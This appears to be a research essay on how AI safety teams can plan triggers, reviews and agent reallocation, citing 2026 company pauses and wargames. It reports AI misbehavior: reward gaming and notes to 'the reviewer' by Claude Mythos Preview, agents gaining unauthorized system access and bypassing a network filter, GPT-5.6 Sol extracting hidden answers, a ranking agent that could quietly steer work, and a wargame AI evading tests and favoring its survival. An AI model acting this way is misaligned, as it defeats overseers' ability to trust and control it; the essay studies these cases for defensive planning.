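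No company is going to take agents away from a team to test whether they had doubled its speed. The result would also be hard to interpret, because a team that has let agents write most of its code will struggle without them even if they never made it twice as fast. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code agents write on their own, whether agents can do tasks that take people weeks, and how useful technical staff say the agents are.

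The second threshold is the point at which agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from only a handful of people. Clymer and colleagues gave no metric for it because they thought the evidence needed was too varied to specify in advance. They described both thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action. A safety team could still use the thresholds to set a deadline, since Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend need over two years of preparation.

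Some triggers depend on judgement. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes reacting to a warning sign when it leads well-informed experts to believe that a model is less well aligned than expected, or has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. This covers faults nobody thought to measure. But the essay adds that such judgements must take account of competitors, so the same sign might stop a project in a calm year but not during crunch time. A team could reduce this competitive pressure by having the experts record whether the sign is serious before anyone discusses the consequences of a delay.

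### Why a plan needs review dates

Triggers only cover changes that somebody anticipated. As the agents improve, a rule can also go out of date without any single event to show it.

If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, in a quarter. With the exponent of 0.39 from METR's game, research speed then grows by a factor of 1.68^0.39, or about 1.22. The factor is 1.5 over six months and 2.25 over a year. With the game's higher exponent of 0.57, research speed grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year. Both exponents come from a few players' guesses, but even the lower one would make an annual plan badly wrong by the end of the year.

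The same calculation can help set how often to review. A team that can tolerate its speed being 25% off needs a review about every 3.3 months, while one that can tolerate only 10% needs a review about every six weeks. A half-day review for ten people takes less than 1% of their working time if held quarterly, but 10% if held weekly.

The best assignment of tasks between people and agents changes faster than the team's speed does. At the success rates in METR's game, agents that complete a task half the time in January would complete it about 61% of the time in April and 86% the following January. By the end of the year, a job that a person kept in January because agents were unreliable may be a waste of that person's time. The review should therefore cover who does what, the thresholds in each rule, and who makes the decisions.

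Reviews also show whether people act on the triggers. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A team could log every dismissed alarm and recheck a sample at each review date.

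### Moving agents between research directions

Most redirection will be less drastic than a pause. A team with many agents and ideas has to decide each week which ideas get more agents. One explicit method is successive halving, which machine-learning engineers use to choose among many possible model settings. The team might start 16 research directions with a small budget each, score them after a fixed time, drop the worse half and double the budget of the rest.

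| Round | Directions | Agent-weeks for each | Total agent-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

With 16 agents, each round takes one week, and the team has a winner after four weeks. The winner has received 15 agent-weeks of work, whereas an even split of the same 64 agent-weeks would have given each direction four. The method also sets dates for stopping work on directions, and people find it hard to stop work on their own ideas.

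Moving agents to the highest-scoring directions in each round works only if the score is a good guide to what the team cares about. More agent time reduces noise in a score, but it cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a team starts with 16 directions whose true value varies with a standard deviation of one point. The best will typically be about 1.8 points above average, and a perfect score would identify it. If the score has a correlation of only 0.3 with true value, the highest-scoring direction will on average be only about 0.5 points above average, however much agent time the team uses. A direction that exploits a flaw in the score is a worse problem, because it wins every round and ends up with all the agents.

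Slow directions are the most likely to be dropped too early. If four of the 16 directions are theoretical and have nothing to score after a week, the team will drop all four in the first round, regardless of their merit. A team can avoid this by comparing them only with one another and giving them longer rounds. For fuzzy tasks, a person may need to choose which directions continue.

A team can also check whether the score is working by assigning two of its 16 agents to dropped directions picked at random. Without this check, the team won't learn what the dropped directions could have produced. If a reviewer who doesn't know which directions the score favored thinks the revived ones are as good as the survivors, the team should stop relying on the score.

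Using one test repeatedly causes a related problem. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes responding to a misaligned model by finding the cause, rewinding its training and trying again. It warns that each new attempt selects a little for models that can pass the tests without being aligned. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model that has a 10% chance of passing any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes all of them is about 40% with two tests and about one in 20,000 with six. The essay therefore calls for about half a dozen different methods, and for a change of plan if training keeps failing in the same way. A team choosing among research directions could likewise use a different test in each round.

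Deciding which research directions to continue is hard to supervise. Over the four rounds someone has to judge 30 reports, which is 60 hours of work at two hours each, so the team will be tempted to have an agent rank them. That agent would then control what the other agents work on. If it swapped eighth and ninth place in the first round, it would end one direction and save another, and nobody would have much reason to ask why because the two scores would be close. The dropped direction would produce no results to show that the choice was wrong. A team could let agents rank the directions that are clearly good or bad and have a person decide the close cases.

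### What AI companies redirected in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped or moved work several times in 2026. Most of the cases concern reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practices tasks, called environments, and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's August pauses followed a July cybersecurity test in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that its new model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Later that month, Anthropic described pauses it had made after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests.

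| When | What the company did | What triggered it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview | The model was gaming its rewards | A restart from an earlier version, with changed environments |
| April, about a month | Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments | Flawed environments were arriving faster than reviewers could fix them, and some runs had trained on models' private reasoning by accident | New certification for each repaired environment |
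| From early April | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | The company judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses | Exit criteria for each team, which most met by early summer |
| August, several weeks | Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models | The unauthorized access | A new real-time monitor, though some environments still await manual review |
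| Summer, two weeks | OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run | The same | New safety and security requirements in place |

The engineers' move at Anthropic began in early April, months before the summer's incidents became public. It is easy to misdate because Anthropic first disclosed it on August 31, in the same post as its response to those incidents, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the two together. Anthropic's security team directed the effort and put it ahead of other work, including research, where necessary. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left the training of new models to work on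 safeguards. This is the closest public example of a company acting on a forecast rather than in response to an accident. It also had the clearest end point, because each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work.

The February case had a more specific trigger. Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and it kept adding disclaimers to collect a reward for honesty. Anthropic caught this after three days of training, so going back lost little progress. The April freeze came after the checking system had fallen behind. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments. A rule based on the backlog of unchecked environments might have started the freeze sooner.

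Outsiders cannot tell who made most of these decisions. Anthropic names its security team in the April case and otherwise writes "we". OpenAI names the teams that answer an urgent alarm, but not who paused the training runs or who could have refused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart on August 28 to new requirements being in place but does not say who checked them. A safety team writing its own rules should find out whether its head can stop a run or only ask someone else to.

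OpenAI paused work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition is much vaguer than the exit criteria Anthropic set for its teams in April. After the August pause, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner had argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than set a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Her approach requires someone to write the standards down before the pause ends.

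None of these cases involved moving a large amount of AI labor to alignment research. Anthropic moved people, mostly to security, and the pauses stopped work without reassigning the agents. A pause can also take away the safety team's own agents. After the July break-in, OpenAI suspended its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to the new, more secure systems. A playbook should specify which projects can continue on an older model or a secure local one, since a team may lose access to its best agents when it most wants to investigate them.

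### Whether a company will keep its promise

Cotra's main worry about using AI labor for safety was that companies would not do enough of it. She noted that they had not promised any specific share of their AI labor to safety, and that competitive pressure would be strongest when the time came to redirect it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them (0.1%) to safety.

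She hoped companies would raise the share gradually. Going from 0.1% to 10% in one step would be a hundredfold increase. Spread over twelve months, the same increase would be about 47% each month, and a company that missed a month would find out early that its plan was failing. She also wanted regular reports of how much human labor, computing power and fine-tuning effort went to safety and how much to new capabilities.

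Cotra doubted that a law could require companies to devote a set share to safety research, because somebody would have to decide what counts and check it in every team, and regulators lack the technical staff. The definition matters because OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. A company that counted such monitoring could come close to meeting a 15% pledge without doing any alignment research. If companies agreed to devote the same share, they would avoid the fear of falling behind, but Cotra thought such an agreement would probably conflict with antitrust law.

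Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company dropped this commitment in the February 2026 update of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued. A pause by the most careful company could indeed leave the lead to the least careful one, but this argument applies most strongly in a close race, when a commitment would be most useful.

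Later events support both sides. Companies do sometimes slow down voluntarily. Anthropic paused some of its work in April and August without any general pledge to do so, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. But these pauses were partial, lasted weeks and mostly followed an embarrassing failure, and the companies decided for themselves when to stop. They are weak evidence about whether a company would give up a quarter of its AI labor for a year because of a risk that had not yet caused any harm.

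A rule may rely on people who later leave. By August, Axios had reported that OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior staff with safety or alignment backgrounds had left. In October David Robinson, who had led drafting of the company's current safety framework, resigned and published an essay that thezvi quoted at length. He argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He could not recall a colleague who had experience making such systems safe.

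The same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and Balesni said he had heard that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. OpenAI said the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, staff who fear for their jobs may hesitate to report the evidence that a trigger depends on.

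The newest commitments concern outside scrutiny. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced an October 9 statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said they were finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors and were committed to embedding them in the company. They also agreed that keeping advanced models open to monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Neither commitment specifies what share of AI labor should go to safety. Embedded assessors could still help a safety team if it gave them a dated copy of its rules. They could then check when a trigger fired, whether the named person acted before the deadline, and whether anyone had changed the threshold shortly beforehand.

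## Writing and testing a plan before the conditions exist

A safety team has to set its triggers and deadlines for crunch time while the only models it can study are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Researchers disagree about how much a team can learn from such models. The answer affects what the team should do now and how much it should trust its plan.

### Whether weak evidence is worth collecting

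The 2025 forum thread that dated early crunch time from the training of a dangerous model also defended experiments on today's models, while accepting that they are weak proxies for questions about models nobody has built yet. The exact results would be almost useless to a crunch-time team. But the thread argued that spending months now to save days later made sense even for experiments that teach very little, because a company might have far fewer safety researchers in crunch time than the whole field has today.

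The author expected the savings to come from rough lessons about which technique to try first and from reusable tools, such as Inspect for running evaluations and TransformerLens for examining a language model's inner workings. The field would also learn who is good at which kind of work. The author compared this practice to soldiers training with laser tag.

Suppose one researcher spends 60 working days on such an experiment, and it later saves a team of 30 people two days each. The team saves 60 days in total, so the project breaks even if an hour in crunch time is worth the same as an hour now. If the team has only five people, it saves ten days, and an hour in crunch time would have to be worth six hours now for the project to break even.

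The main objection was that weak experiments can do harm. An ideal reasoner never loses by seeing more evidence, because it gives a poor experiment almost no weight. People are worse at this, so a team might enter crunch time confident in wrong conclusions, and lose time or miss a fatal problem. The author conceded that the problem was real and was part of the reason for writing the post. The author thought experienced researchers know to draw only qualitative lessons, while junior ones may mistake their seniors' warnings for ordinary modesty. The critic doubted even the experienced researchers' qualitative lessons, because an experiment often measures something other than what its designers believe. In that case the lesson may also be wrong, and the team would do best to ignore it.

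The calculation above can include this risk. If a correct lesson saves the team two days and a wrong one wastes ten, the experiment helps only if the chance of a wrong lesson is below 2/12, or about 17%. If the team would notice the error after three days, the limit rises to 2/5, or 40%. A team can make weak evidence safer to use by writing down, next to each lesson, the quickest test that could refute it on the real model. This does not help if the wrong lesson hides a fatal problem that nobody tests for.

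Others in the thread disagreed that present work is worth so little. One argued that particularly good research today can be worth as much as the same amount of research in crunch time. Another said the same of well-directed theory but called poorly directed theory almost useless. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, suspected that people who expect most of the relevant work to happen at crunch time lack ideas, though he granted that their reasoning had some logic.

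The disagreement matters less for choosing projects than it seems to. The author advised starting from a problem the team will face in crunch time, reasoning about how it might unfold, finding a point of real uncertainty, and building a small experiment that captures it. That approach would also produce better research by the critics' standards. The author advised against spending effort now on arguments that current models are safe, because the best such argument is that they are too weak to do much damage, and that argument will fail for the stronger models that matter.

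### Writing down what the plan assumes

A playbook also depends on assumptions about the agents, the reviewers and the company's leaders. If a plan depends on eight independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all eight hold is only 43%. If the team writes each assumption beside the step that depends on it, they can revise only that step when the assumption turns out to be wrong.

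The sample page below covers the ten working days between an imaginary company training a new model and letting its staff use it. The company's safety team wrote the page on December 1, 2026. The agents in it run on the company's previous model, and all the numbers are invented.

| Step | Assumption | What would show it is false | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3: test whether the new model hides abilities or would collude with its monitor | The older model reliably reports sabotage | It misses more than 4 of 20 planted attempts | When the company changes either model |
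| Days 2–6: agents try 40 prepared fixes for known faults, in four-hour pieces | Agents complete about half of four-hour tasks | The monthly log shows half of 16-hour tasks succeeding, or under 35% of four-hour ones | March 15, 2027 |
| Days 4–8: two people read 30 of the results | Reading one takes two hours | The average passes three hours | March 15, 2027 |
| Day 10: the head of alignment approves or refuses internal use | The company will wait ten working days | Leaders decline to confirm this in writing | Every quarter |

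The page's March expiry date depends on how long it makes sense to divide the work into four-hour pieces. That stops making sense once agents can do 16-hour tasks, which is two doublings away. The time left is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(limit / current level), or 7.2 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that press reports attribute to METR's latest measurements. The team halved this in case progress speeds up. If the page expires too early, the team loses the time of a short meeting, but if it expires too late, the team could spend part of its ten days following bad instructions.

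The page also needs branches for agents that turn out differently from the forecast.

| | Faster agents | Slower agents | Less reliable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Half of 16-hour tasks succeed before March 15 | Under 35% of four-hour tasks succeed | Cheating in over 5% of attempts, or reviewers catch fewer than 10 of 20 planted errors |
| Agents' work | Whole projects, including fixes of their own | The 15 highest-ranked fixes | Ten fixes, each attempted by two different models |
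| People's work | Four reviewers instead of two | Four people write code alongside the agents | Four reviewers read every result |
| Decision | Day 10 | Day 10, with fewer claims to rely on | Day 15 |

Agents can be faster and less reliable at the same time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. The page should therefore say that the last column takes precedence whenever its sign appears.

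In every branch, the team needs private test data, a ranked list of fixes, a monthly log of its agents' success rates, a trusted older model and a named person who can refuse. It should do this work first. Hobbhahn expects better agents to make much preparation obsolete, but most of this work would still be useful. Instructions for agents that run whole projects can wait until the sign of faster agents appears, provided the team can write them within a few days.

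To find weak points in a proposal before any rehearsal, the AI Futures Project recommends trying to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better (*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, 2025). The group thinks many proposals for handling very advanced AI fail this test. Writing out the sample page day by day quickly exposes a gap. If a reviewer finds on day 8 that a test leaked its answers, and repeating the work takes three days, the team cannot finish by day 10. The page needs an earlier cut-off or a right to extend the deadline.

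The story also has to explain why the company waits. At the forum thread's guess of $1 billion a day, a ten-day wait would cost $10 billion, so the promise to wait is probably the story's weakest assumption. The person who wrote a plan can usually imagine it working, so a colleague should write a second story in which it fails.

### Ways of testing the plan

Stories take little effort to write, but they contain only what their writers think of. A team can also test a plan on other people, on real systems and against its own record of predictions.

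| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | A few hours, an invented situation and the real decision-makers | Unclear authority and steps nobody had planned | How well agents would do the work, since a game master decides |
| Drill with present agents | A real system and a staged alarm or outage | Response times and broken procedures | How stronger agents would behave |
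| People standing in for agents | Skilled researchers who receive only what an agent would | Gaps in task descriptions and in review | Mistakes that only machines make, and work at machine speed |
| Planted faults | Errors or sabotage with a private record of each | A catch rate | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Looking back at predictions | Dated forecasts with probabilities | A record of accuracy and of which assumptions failed | Whether the forecaster will be right in new conditions |

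**Tabletop exercises.** The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and technology companies racing to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An elicitation expert questioned the game's three senior facilitators, who reported that players running companies usually emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. They also reported that players struggled to trust agreements to slow down and that deception was common.

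This only weakly supports Cotra's worry that companies will not redirect enough labor to safety. The evidence is what three people who run the game remember, and the game's rules determine how AI develops. The 43 games had similar rules, so they are closer to one study repeated many times than to 43 separate studies. The facilitators also found that even American players had trouble switching between playing a president of one party and a president of the other, so a safety team would do better to have its real head and deputies play themselves, as METR's staff did.

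The AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise based on *AI 2027*. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with a dozen people in which each 30-minute round represented a few months. One person played the entire AI safety community, so participants could learn little from the game about how a safety team should divide its work.

Another player wrote about two of these exercises. In one, the US government led an international pause and the humans won easily. In the other, China wanted a pause but had little to offer the United States, and the AIs won easily. The American companies' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehavior, which this AI avoided. A safety team could check now whether its own tests would detect a model that seeks power while respecting some ethical limits, though the player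 knew of no good tests for this. One person invented the AI's strategy, so the exercise gives the team a question to investigate but doesn't show how likely the danger is.

RAND, an American research organization, says in its *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI. Most of the published ones concern governments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits public anger over AI. Players struggled to identify who was behind the attacks in time to respond.

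*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the RAND exercises most useful to a safety team. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, for sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, so the government lost most of its leverage. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. This is good evidence that missing triggers cause delay, but no group had thresholds, so the exercises cannot show how much time thresholds would save.

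A team need not spend a whole day on such an exercise. One person who had played both a 90-minute game and an AI Futures exercise of more than six hours thought they had learned about as much from each. The player complained that outcomes in both depended on quick decisions by a busy game master.

**Drills with present agents.** A drill uses a working system instead of a game master. The team can stage an alarm and time how long the people on duty take to pause an agent. It could also switch off its best model for a day and list the projects that stop. OpenAI had to switch off its best model in some research clusters after the Hugging Face break-in.

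On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include drills, severity scores, independent auditors, and a rule that work starts or resumes only when leaders are satisfied with the safeguards. The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security, and a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A team that logs near-misses can use them as realistic scenarios in its next drill.

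Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a team can reliably stop an agent. If a team paused the agent within 30 minutes in all 12 monthly drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Current agents may also be easier to stop than later ones because they are worse at hiding copies of themselves and misleading investigators.

OpenAI's teams also work through a range of potential scenarios in preparedness exercises, a spokesperson told Axios (Curi 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reported that the industry's planning focused on the political reaction to a catastrophe, and mainly on educating members of Congress. By late November 2026, no AI company or government institute had published a rehearsal of alignment research itself, though companies may have run some in private.

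People can stand in for AI agents when testing a plan. Adler played the AI in his AI Futures session. Dice determined its values, and it ended up preferring its own survival to the good of humanity. He noted that the method is limited because his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be.

The method should work better for agents that are only somewhat stronger than today's. To test whether it could use 200 hours of agent work that arrives overnight, a team could give a written task description to five researchers from outside the project, let them work for a week without asking questions, and deliver all their results to the team on one morning. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's August study used for a researcher, this would cost $30,000. The team would learn whether its descriptions are clear and how long it takes to work through the results. It would not see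 the errors an agent would make, and human researchers would probably notice a badly chosen question that an agent would just answer.

A team can also test its plan by planting errors, as in the earlier method of hiding them among agents' outputs. Someone could feed a false reading into a trigger and record whether the named person acts before the deadline.

In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 "got many things right", including the rise of chatbots, export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. These successes are impressive, but calculating a success rate would require counting the misses too.

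In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use agents. He found that real research tasks were messier and agents' horizons on them far shorter. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements implied. Naam still called many of the forecasters' predictions stunningly accurate. Researchers may give agents harder work of the same length as the agents improve, which would hide some progress in his comparison. Even so, his results are a good reason to keep a branch for slower agents and to prefer the team's own log to a public trend.

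A team can make its record easier to judge by attaching a probability and a date to each prediction. It will need many predictions, because a forecaster who gives every prediction an 80% chance but is right only 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right.

### What would check METR's expectations

METR's rehearsal included predictions that can now be checked against real events. Kwa wrote in March 2026 that METR expected agents with a 200-hour horizon in 12 to 18 months, or between March and September 2027. Growing from 12 hours to 200 in that time would take about four doublings, one every 3.0 to 4.4 months.

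METR published its updated measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the task length was 40 hours in November, it would reach 200 hours around the start of August 2027.

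This date is hard to check. Kwa wrote in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that the error bars on time horizons had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models near the limit of the test. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of two either way spans 7.2 months, which is longer than the six-month window in METR's forecast. METR could measure a 200-hour horizon in 2027 and still not know whether the agents had arrived early, on time or late.

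Calibrating long tasks also takes a lot of labor. The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The November update added much longer ones. If METR wanted 30 tasks of 200 hours each, with two people completing every task, it would need 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six person-years. By the time the work was finished, the agents might have passed the new limit as well.

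Cheating also distorts the result. METR said its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes would credit the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures lowers the horizon even though the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

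A single time horizon also doesn't describe an agent's abilities across a safety team's work. Kwa noted that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so an agent with a 200-hour horizon on software might manage only two to five hours on a task that requires reading a screen. The November update also tested judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a large part of METR's job, so the assumption in Kwa's game that agents would be decent at messy work currently looks more doubtful than the date.

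METR can test the predicted speedup without waiting for 200-hour agents. The game's exponents of 0.39 and 0.57 imply that going from a 12-hour to a 40-hour horizon should make METR's staff about 1.6 to 2 times faster than in February 2026. METR could assign each task at random to February's model or the newest one and record how long the task takes. Staff estimates would be poor evidence, given how much people overrate their own gains. If task times typically vary by a factor of about 2.2, METR would need roughly 90 tasks to detect a speedup of 1.6 reliably, and about 400 to tell 1.6 from 2.

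Kwa's prediction about delays is easier to check. METR would only need to record when each project starts and stops waiting for reviewers, experiments, researchers or agents. If waiting for reviewers still takes up more than half of the elapsed time, as in his imagined 42-day project, that would support the prediction, whatever the agents' time horizon turns out to be.

If the November figures are right, METR could soon play Kwa's proposed 50-hour version of the game with real agents. Players would write down which tasks they expect each agent to finish before letting the agents try. Three players with 16 tasks each would produce 48 scored predictions, enough to notice if agents succeeded 60% of the time when players had expected 80%.
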